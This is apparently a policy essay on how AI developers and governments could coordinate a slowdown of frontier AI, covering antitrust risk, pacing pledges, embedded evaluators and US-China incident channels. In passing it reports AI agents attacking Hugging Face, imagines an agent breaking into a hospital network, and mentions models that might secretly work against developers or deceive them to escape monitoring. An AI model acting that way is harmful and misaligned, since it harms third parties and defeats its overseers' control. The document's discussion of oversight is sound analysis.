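The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they object to the "shortcut" of collective restraint. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The Supreme Court took much the same position in its 1978 ruling against the engineers.

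The plaintiffs want a jury trial, triple damages and a court order barring joint limits on the pace of development, computing power, training or release dates. Suppose 50 million people pay $20 a month, and slower progress makes a year's subscription worth 5 percent less. The loss is $600 million, which triples to $1.8 billion. Under American law, the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies, which could not make the others pay their share. A small developer that joined a pacing agreement would therefore risk damages far out of proportion to its own sales, so the first signers would probably be large companies.

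The court has not yet decided whether an illegal agreement existed. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026). On 16 November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* reported that the judge had refused to let the company separate (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

The same four companies now also face the opposite demand. On 12 November a group of nonprofits asked a California court to stop them and Meta from developing or releasing new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. If the nonprofits won, the companies would have to stop without any agreement among themselves.

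### Whether developers need an exemption

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning established developers would use the combination to keep out competitors.

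Mondaq reports that Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thinks existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety. He offered to meet with any frontier developer that has a concern. In April his predecessor, Omeed Assefi, said he was open to "creative solutions" but wanted to crack down on unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

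Former officials have been just as sceptical. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, said there was "no AI exemption from laws already on the books". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division in the same period, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. The former FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya agrees, according to Legal 500.

They are probably right about threat reports and joint testing. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller), a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins also finds more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. But the same firm considers the rule of reason a fragile defence for an agreement to slow innovation. Kanter also said that AI companies need not coordinate to deliver safe products. That is a good answer if the danger comes from careless companies, but a weaker one if careful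 companies are rushing because their rivals are, since no company can fix that alone.

The main argument against an exemption is that companies have often used safety as an excuse to limit competition. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the developers' request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Another critic, aicentral, notes in *The “Safety” Cartel* that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. Big investors' stakes in developers add to the suspicion. Microsoft, for example, owns about 27 percent of OpenAI, and Google's parent company holds a stake in Anthropic while competing with it.

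Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) wanted official guidance instead of an exemption. In December 2024, the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* describes a joint inquiry into new guidelines, but the agencies had issued no replacement by July 2026. The International Center for Law & Economics worries that companies forgo collaborations because they are unsure of the law. It suggested a safe zone for joint research by companies with a combined market share below 25 percent, according to aicentral. Such a safe zone would do little for pacing, which works only if nearly all the leading developers take part.

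Developers can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge a planned arrangement. They describe the plan in writing and supply any documents the department requests, though the department may decline to give a view. The procedure covers only future conduct, so it can't settle whether the four companies broke the law in September.

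A favourable letter gives limited protection because the department can change its mind, and subscribers, state governments and foreign authorities can still sue, though Mondaq notes that courts may find official guidance persuasive. Review need not be slow. In 2020, during the pandemic, the agencies promised to answer urgent health requests within a week. The department then let several drug companies share information about their capacity to make antibody treatments, as long as they did not discuss prices. Developers could seek the same treatment now for joint tests and incident reports, and leave any limit on pace out of the request so that it does not delay the rest.

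The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and companies that follow one have a defence against antitrust suits. An agreement to slow down might qualify, but a president would have to be willing to sponsor it. Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

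### Which bargaining tools survive

When the parties are companies, payment is one of the first tools they lose. In the 1930s, major American oil companies bought surplus petrol from independent refiners to keep prices up. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that this was illegal outright, and that federal officials' knowledge of the scheme gave the companies no immunity. Legal 500 says the White House accord of September 2026 gives developers who rely on it no immunity either.

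The Court has been more flexible about drug companies that pay a rival to delay a cheaper copy, because those payments often settle patent disputes. Since 2013 it has judged them by the rule of reason, but they can still be illegal. A leading AI lab that paid another to postpone a training run would have no patent dispute to cite in its defense. A lab can safely give away its testing tools if it asks for no restraint in return. A government could pay a developer to slow down, since the two do not compete.

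Linking issues is risky for similar reasons. Suppose Google offered Anthropic cheaper computing power in return for a slower release schedule. Each might gain, as the two states did by trading chips for testing, but a court would see a company rewarding its competitor for holding back.

Ordinary business deals already attract lawsuits. In *Bryant et al v Microsoft Corporation* (2025), the plaintiffs argue that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI is anticompetitive and has injured them. *X Says OpenAI Can't Nix IPhone Placement Antitrust Case* (Koenig, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI and its sister company X are suing over the use of ChatGPT in Apple devices. SpaceXAI is opposing OpenAI in that case while being its co-defendant in another court. Developers would do better to settle safety commitments separately from their commercial deals, even where combining them would benefit everyone more.

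Conditional commitments, which bind only once a stated condition is met, are also less useful between companies. One state can tell another, "We will pause if you do." In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive made a similar offer, telling investors that the company would stop cutting prices if its only major rival did the same. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, although the rival had not accepted. A developer can avoid the problem by choosing a condition that does not involve its rivals, such as a model failing a particular test, but then it has no assurance that they will stop too.

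Developers also can't easily punish outsiders with trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol. If the leading AI companies asked chipmakers and cloud providers not to supply a newcomer, they could be organising an illegal boycott. They have to persuade the newcomer to join or rely on governments to act.

Verification is easier between companies than between states. An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer. Anthropic has committed to admitting such evaluators whatever its rivals do, and Holland & Knight notes that this step requires no coordination between competitors. The company only has to sign a contract that protects its secrets. A state makes a much larger concession when it lets foreign inspectors into a weapons laboratory.

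The contract has to prevent evaluators from passing information between rival developers. An evaluator who works at two developers could tell each when the other plans its next training run, and a court might conclude that the developers had coordinated through her. She should report whether each company kept its own promises without disclosing its schedule. Developers can set up these contracts before they agree on anything with each other, and their records would later help governments decide which limits they can check.

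### Chinese and open-weight developers

China's Anti-Monopoly Law specifically prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology, but it allows exceptions for certain public interests, including environmental protection and disaster relief. A Chinese developer could try to fit AI safety into these exceptions, whereas American courts refuse to weigh such public benefits against competition.

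A Chinese developer such as Moonshot AI could face a lawsuit in the United States if an agreement affected American customers. In 2005 American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C makers for fixing prices and limiting exports. The companies said Beijing had required it. After the case had gone to the Supreme Court and back, an appeals court ordered it dismissed in 2021 because Chinese law had required the conduct. Moonshot would be safer from such a lawsuit if Beijing ordered it to slow down than if it joined a voluntary agreement with OpenAI. It therefore makes sense for the government's order to come first in China, while American developers can start with evaluators and threat reports.

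Chinese developers also have less reason to join an agreement that American companies designed without them. Amodei wants developers in democratic countries to coordinate first. According to Tom's Hardware, China Daily, a state newspaper, compared this to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Sharing incident reports would be an easier way to include Chinese companies early, if both governments allowed it.

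Open-weight developers, in China or elsewhere, have to carry out any promised tests before they publish a model, because nobody can recall it afterwards. Published models also make it easier for others to enter. A newcomer that starts from one may be only eight months behind the signers instead of 18. If the signers are going at half speed, it would catch up in 16 months instead of 36. An agreement among closed developers alone could therefore expire before governments finish negotiating its replacement.

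## Ordering commitments among AI developers

A developer that wants the industry to slow down can slow down first and hope its rivals follow, propose that they all commit together, or commit to slowing down only if its rivals do too. The best choice depends mainly on how much the developer would lose by slowing down alone.

### Four developers and one delay

In an invented example, four developers could each delay their next model by six months. A developer that delays alone loses 10 units of value, mostly from losing customers, and makes nobody noticeably safer because the other three carry on. If all four delay, each loses 2 units, and the added safety is worth 5 to each. The middle rows of the table assume that each developer's loss falls and the safety gain rises as more developers join.

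| Developers that delay | Cost to each of them | Safety gain to everyone | Each that delays gets | Each that races gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | −4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | – |

Going first is a poor bet here. A developer that expects either all three rivals to follow or none should delay only if 3*p* > 10(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that they follow. This requires *p* to be above about 77 percent. The rivals have little reason to follow, because the second developer to delay would get −4 instead of 0, the third 1 instead of 2, and the last 3 instead of 4.

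If all four developers promise together and keep their word, each gets a payoff of 3. But a developer that breaks the promise while the others keep it gets 4, and if two break it, the two that keep it get −4 each. Nobody should rely on such a promise unless someone can find out quickly whether all four are keeping it.

A pledge that binds only if all four developers sign removes the risk of signing, because a developer that signs while another refuses has no obligations. A developer that refuses gets a payoff of 0 instead of 3, because its refusal frees the others to race as well. Once the pledge is in force, each developer could still gain by cheating, so the pledge also needs an outside check and a clause that releases everyone if one of them cheats.

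The pledge's weakness is that a single refusal voids it. Suppose one developer doubts the danger and values the safety gain at 1. Signing would leave it worse off by 1, so it refuses, and each of the others misses out on a gain of 3. Even a developer that wants the delay could threaten to refuse unless the others offer it something.

The four developers could instead agree that the pledge takes effect once three have signed, and binds only those who sign. If each developer is 90 percent likely to sign, independently of the others, the chance that all four sign is 66 percent, while the chance that at least three sign is 95 percent. But with the lower threshold, a developer that expects the other three to sign can get 4 by staying out, compared with 3 by signing. Each would prefer to be the one that stays out, so all four may wait. If only three eventually sign, the average payoff across the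 four is 1.75, compared with 3 if all four sign.

They can fix this by making the three-member version milder. Suppose that if only three sign, they delay for three months instead of six, which halves both the cost and the safety gain. Each signer then gets 0.5 and the outsider gets 2. The outsider would get 3 by joining, so it joins. If it can't join, the others still get 0.5 each. But the fourth developer has a reason to join only if it expects the three to stick to the shorter delay. Once it has refused for good, they would each gain another 0.5 by extending the delay to six months, and if it expects them to do that, it will stay out.

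Which developer is missing also matters. Three leading labs could probably tolerate a fourth staying out if it is a year behind. If the leader is missing, the other three might lose more than the 4 they gain, and the pledge should then name the leader as an essential signer. All of these pledges limit competition, so they carry the antitrust risk described in the last section unless a government requires or sponsors them.

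A developer can take some steps first because it gives up little by doing so. If a company loses 1 by admitting outside evaluators and gains 2 in recruits and customers, it should admit them whatever its rivals do. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes asking new recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company, but the mechanism is believable when a developer gives up little, and much less believable when a delay would lose it 10.

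### From Seoul to the end of the unilateral pause

In May 2024, 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, as well as China's Zhipu AI. Each promised that before the Paris summit in February 2025 it would publish a safety framework setting thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

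These promises were joint but unconditional. A signer was supposed to stop at its threshold even if every rival kept going, which in the example would mean losing 10. The promise was easy to sign because each company chose its own thresholds.

The companies kept their publishing commitments better than one might expect, though not fully. By March 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework. xAI published a draft in February but did not finish it until August. That month, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published details of its safety tests. Google maintained that it was honouring them. Outsiders could check all of this because it concerned published documents, but they had no way to check whether a company would stop training when it reached a threshold.

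Anthropic had already made that promise unilaterally, without making it conditional on what rivals did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, paired levels of dangerous capability with the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

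Anthropic loosened part of its 2023 policy before the question of pausing arose. The policy promised to define the fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth level, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported. A spokesperson called the 2023 text outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024.

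On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause. It argued in a blog post that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Firstpost reports that the company also cited stronger competition and the lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* notes that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

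Anthropic still promises to slow down in some cases. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, but the company no longer promises to delay dangerous work when it lacks a significant lead. A promise that depends on having a lead is easier to keep, and it doesn't require rivals to agree. But Anthropic judges for itself whether its lead is significant, and Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

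Critics disagreed over how much Anthropic had taken back. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode lists the change among his reasons for doubting the company's caution. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued over whether Anthropic had ever promised to pause alone. One conceded that an early description of such policies did not explicitly mention a unilateral pause, but thought it odd to read into it an unstated exception for when rivals keep racing. The 2023 policy seems clear enough. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a line from it in which the company wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind.

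Anthropic's argument about weaker rivals is sound, but it was just as sound in 2023. Anthropic kept its promise while doing so required no sacrifice, and dropped it when it might have required one. Rivals should therefore give little weight to a developer's promise to make a large sacrifice alone if the developer can rewrite that promise. Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. It did publish the versions, so outsiders could at least see that it had dropped the commitment.

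In July 2026, employees of rival frontier developers jointly signed the letter mentioned earlier, which asked the US government to prepare for pacing. They could not commit their employers to anything, so outsiders had no promise to check.

The letter may still have made it less risky for a company to delay alone. One risk is that ambitious researchers might leave for a faster rival. If many researchers want a slower pace, that risk shrinks, and racing may drive people away instead. In September two employees quit Anthropic with public warnings, Business Standard reports. Jacob Coxon said that AI companies were racing to build systems they might not be able to control, and Jon Benton said that they were underinvesting in safety.

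### The three-step plan and the accord

Amodei published his three-step plan on 12 September 2026. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling powerful ones. He said he changed his mind because AI models had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and because the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown how misaligned models could behave as a group. He hoped a slowdown would give alignment research an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability.

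The plan starts with the easiest step, Anthropic's commitment to admit embedded evaluators. Amodei wanted governments to require the same of other frontier developers. Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. The United States and its allies would then seek agreements with authoritarian governments, for which he listed the four levels described earlier. Amodei did not insist on this order, but his reason for it was that evaluators with desks, badges and company laptops can check whether a developer is doing what it says, and without such checks the later promises would be hard to believe.

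His rivals answered the same day. Altman agreed about pacing and was the only one to match the commitment, promising that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access" (TheWrap, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Hassabis supported the direction and tied it to his July proposal for a standards body, which would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown.

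Musk's endorsement did not commit his company to anything. He also reshared an interview in which he had suggested that developers give competitors early access to their models to look for security risks. Competitors have the skill to find flaws and a strong motive to report them, but they would also have a motive to exaggerate them and would see a rival's product before its customers did. An evaluator that doesn't sell models seems a better choice for most of this work.

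By the end of the day, one company had made a unilateral commitment to evaluators and another had matched it. Nobody had agreed to a delay. Outsiders couldn't check either commitment until the terms came out a month or two later.

The companies next acted jointly on 29 September, when the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team test those controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of fixing any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and wrote that it might eventually make sense to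 turn these steps into law.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). It has no penalties, and the signers did not specify who would choose the auditors or what standards the auditors would apply. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". An outsider could check whether a company had appointed an auditor and a board committee. But without a common standard, one company's auditor could approve what another's would reject.

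The accord requires little that would burden a company acting alone, which is probably why six companies signed it within three weeks of Amodei's essay. It does not limit the pace of AI development. But it gave the companies a public reason to admit evaluators, and OpenAI cited it when admitting them in November.

### What the evaluators can see and publish

On 15 October, Anthropic announced its first embedded team, which came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can look at that material and publish their conclusions.

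The two sides had argued about how much the evaluators could publish. Reuters reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication because they feared leaking trade secrets, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic then became more open in the negotiations, giving up any veto over METR's findings but keeping a right to narrow redactions. METR may publicly question those redactions as long as it does not reveal what they cover.

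Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. METR has the highest, and other evaluators have less access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in this tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four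 firms*).

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Ongoing, under Anthropic's pledge | Pilots, such as four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce |
| Scope | Safety practices, incidents and risks in general | One agreed subject for each assessor |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams | The models, data and staff relevant to the subject |
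| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Internal Slack messages, and free conversation with staff who lack prior approval |
| Publication | No veto, but narrow redactions | Redactions, and in Apollo's case no use of what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

These terms fall well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, asked people to imagine an "employee" with no Slack access who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects its relationships with them to deepen, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

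In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the four choices but points out that none of the assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, a gap that matters more than Slack. If OpenAI promised to delay a training run, these contracts would not let anyone confirm that it had. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the programme a retreat from Altman's pledge. So OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment in September, but by November its terms matched only part of it.

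METR's other work at Anthropic shows how much an outside check can achieve. In an assessment separate from the embedded team's work, METR interviewed staff, studied internal data and found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

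METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that explaining what was driving the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster.

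An evaluator can't explain why a company is speeding up without revealing a lot about the company's methods, but she can answer yes or no when asked whether it has observed a waiting period. Developers would do well to begin with commitments that can be checked this way.

### The statements of 30 November

On 30 November, within hours of each other, the heads of several leading developers called for limits. Amodei outlined a possible law consisting of risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. He also wanted the government to have the power to block training or releases. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that only a law can ensure that everyone complies.

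He presented Anthropic's own first steps alongside the proposal. They included the 14-day wait described earlier and a delay of at least six weeks in starting to train its next model. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he called six weeks very substantial, given how close the companies are. A six-week delay would use up about three quarters of a two-month lead.

NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost". So each of the two leading rivals has now delayed for some weeks without making its delay depend on the other's. Outsiders know about both delays mainly from the companies' own statements, although METR's team at Anthropic can check the six weeks.

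These delays are consistent with the example because they were short. A company might lose 1 rather than 10 by waiting a few weeks, and fixing a serious safety problem in that time can make up for the loss. The delays suggest that developers will take small steps alone, but it remains unclear whether any developer would take a large one.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. They said OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. In a passage that Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes, they argued that shared standards would keep the more careful companies from losing out.

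They suggested defining the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability *p*ᵢ at each of *N* places in a text, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI decided to publish how its models' perplexity has changed over time, although the data are commercially sensitive.

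Using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure would make it easier to write a pledge that all developers could sign. But scores are comparable only if everyone tests on the same text and divides it into words or word fragments in the same way, and a model that saw the text in training will score better than it should. Training a model to act as an agent can also make it much more dangerous without improving its predictions. OpenAI would therefore use perplexity alongside other tests. It decided on its own to publish the figures, and someone with access to the models would have to confirm them.

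Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation". The statements were similar in spirit, but the companies did not sign anything together. VandeHei and Allen note that 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay, the United States had no new laws or real enforcement.

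### Four objections to the developers' plans

Amodei published his first essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his business. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that every proposal in the essay benefits Anthropic, which was leading the race, and that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the listing.

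Another writer, Alberto, replies that Amodei was asking for safety regulation long before he had the power to shape it, and that needing to satisfy investors does not make him dishonest. Anthropic went public about two weeks before 30 November, so a wish to promote the listing can't explain the second essay or the six-week delay. The company's shares rose more than 10 percent on 30 November, but they were recovering from a fall the week before, and one day of trading is weak evidence of whether investors mind a slower pace.

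The company's other decisions are mixed evidence of its motives. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi), Mowshowitz recounts an exchange in which Calvin listed Anthropic's $500 billion in deals for computing power and its heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei answered with decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Both lists are accurate but incomplete. A rival trying to predict Anthropic's behaviour would do better to look at what its evaluators confirm than to try to determine the company's motives.

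David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, made the charge of regulatory capture. He argues that Amodei's rules impose fixed costs that a large lab with a single family of models can absorb, but that most start-ups and businesses adapting many small models for their own use could not. VandeHei and Allen respond that small models have their own risks, especially when anyone can download and alter them.

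A size threshold would answer most of Sacks's objection. California's 2025 law on frontier AI reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a federal law could do the same. The threshold would not help a well-funded start-up close to the frontier, which would have to pay for evaluators before it had much income. But such a start-up can train a dangerous model, so exempting it would defeat the purpose, and the government could pay for its evaluators instead.

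Karpf's main objection is that companies should not write their own rules. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. He also worries that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the employees beside them will eventually apply to join the company, since Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He expects embedded evaluators to be less like bank supervisors and more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

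Anthropic responds that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially. METR's November findings were unflattering, so capture is not inevitable, at least not within a few months. OpenAI's contracts are stronger evidence for Karpf's view. A company that can choose its evaluators and set their scope can promise full access in September and deliver much less in November. By November Amodei was also asking for a legal requirement, so he and Karpf now agree that one is needed, though they still disagree about how much say Anthropic should have in drafting it.

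Chinese officials and state media attacked the plan as a product of the Cold War. In a passage Alberto quotes, Global Times called it an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Amodei can reply that his third step is an agreement with China.

But the charge is partly accurate, because Amodei does want to keep China behind. The Indian Express reports that he, like McGuire, thinks a wider American lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits. On 30 November he backed three more bills to tighten export controls. A Chinese developer has no reason to sign a pledge that comes with that strategy. It could still admit evaluators it chooses or publish its safety tests, since neither step requires it to accept Amodei's plan or wait for an American company to sign.

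## Connecting company commitments to agreements between states

American developers want a law before they slow down by much, because only a law would also bind their rivals. On 8 September 2026, Bessent gave Washington's reason for not slowing down: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which quotes him, also describes a post by China's state broadcaster that told Washington to apply rules to its own companies before asking anything of China's. So the developers are waiting for Washington to legislate, Washington is waiting for Beijing to pause, and Beijing is waiting for Washington to regulate the developers.

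Computer scientists call this a circular wait, where each program holds something the next one needs, so none can continue. The wait ends if one program goes first and releases what it holds, or if someone arranges for all of them to get what they need at once, and governments have roughly the same two options.

A party needs to wait for others only before making commitments it would regret making alone. It can report incidents, for example, without waiting for a rival to do the same. Even on pausing, Bessent's objection would disappear if China agreed to slow down, though the Center for American Progress admits that he might then find another.

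### Why a deal has to pass at home

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a game on two levels. Negotiators bargain with each other, and each also bargains with groups at home that can block the result, such as legislators, ministries and industries. Putnam called the set of deals those groups would approve the negotiator's *win-set*. Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

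Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how many days a developer must wait before it uses a new model to build the next one. Congress would accept up to 45 days. China's leaders fear a rushed American model and would accept nothing under 30 days. Any wait from 30 to 45 days could pass in both countries. If a scandal lowers Congress's limit to 20 days, no deal can pass, even if both negotiators personally want 30 days.

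A limit of 35 would help an American negotiator who wanted a short wait, because she could truthfully tell Beijing that Congress would reject anything longer. Opposition at home can improve a country's terms, but too much of it makes agreement impossible. Domestic opposition has probably shrunk the US win-set on chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a spying scandal at Nvidia led members of both parties to push for stricter chip export controls.

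Putnam distinguished deliberate cheating from *involuntary defection*, in which a negotiator signs in good faith and then can't get approval at home. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that set limits for rich countries and none for developing ones. American negotiators accepted such a treaty in Kyoto that December, and President Clinton never sent it to the Senate.

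A US president can make a commitment to China about AI without congressional approval, but may lack the legal power to make an unwilling developer comply with it. The export controls that the US government applied to two Anthropic models in June are a poor basis for limiting training inside the United States.

Chinese negotiators also have to satisfy people at home. According to Asia Society, the foreign and commerce ministries can take part in talks but can't direct the military, the security services or the economic planners. It suggests that Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, could become important because he has influence over both the national security commission and the body that oversees the internet regulator.

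An international agreement can also help a government adopt a policy that is disputed at home. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise to the world level. Putnam found that some officials in each government already wanted the policy that foreign governments were demanding, and that the agreement helped them overcome opposition from their colleagues.

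AI could follow the same pattern. Many American developers and legislators already want federal rules, and a Chinese commitment would weaken the objection that China will race ahead. The Center for American Progress suspects that Chinese party leaders feel in control of their own labs and worry more about an American lab releasing a dangerous model in haste. If so, Chinese officials who want safety rules could argue that China must accept them to get American labs restrained.

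### How news of an incident would reach the other government

The incident channel that the two governments agreed to in September is the simplest place to connect companies' duties to states' promises. If an American company's AI agent broke into a hospital network in Chengdu, the company would have to notice and tell its own government. An official would then have to decide whether the incident met the threshold agreed with Beijing. Only then could Washington notify Beijing, where somebody would have to understand the message and know whom to warn.

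If any of these steps fails, China may find the intruder before it hears from the US government. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

In the United States, the main missing link is the first one, because no general law requires developers to report AI incidents to the federal government. Tam, in *United States*, notes that California has required large developers to report critical incidents since January 2026 and that New York's law takes effect in January 2027. But California's reports go to the state government, which has no part in the talks with Beijing.

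American lawmakers also disagree about which incidents AI developers should report. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the California and New York laws with a federal draft from June 2026. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident was broader than the states' in one respect, because it did not require actual harm. But it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which the state laws include. The United States will struggle to agree on a reporting threshold with China until it has settled on one domestically.

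The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would partly fill the gap between company commitments and agreements between states by requiring companies to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. But the bill covers only systems offered to outside customers, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began during a test of an unreleased model, so OpenAI might not have had to report it under that wording.

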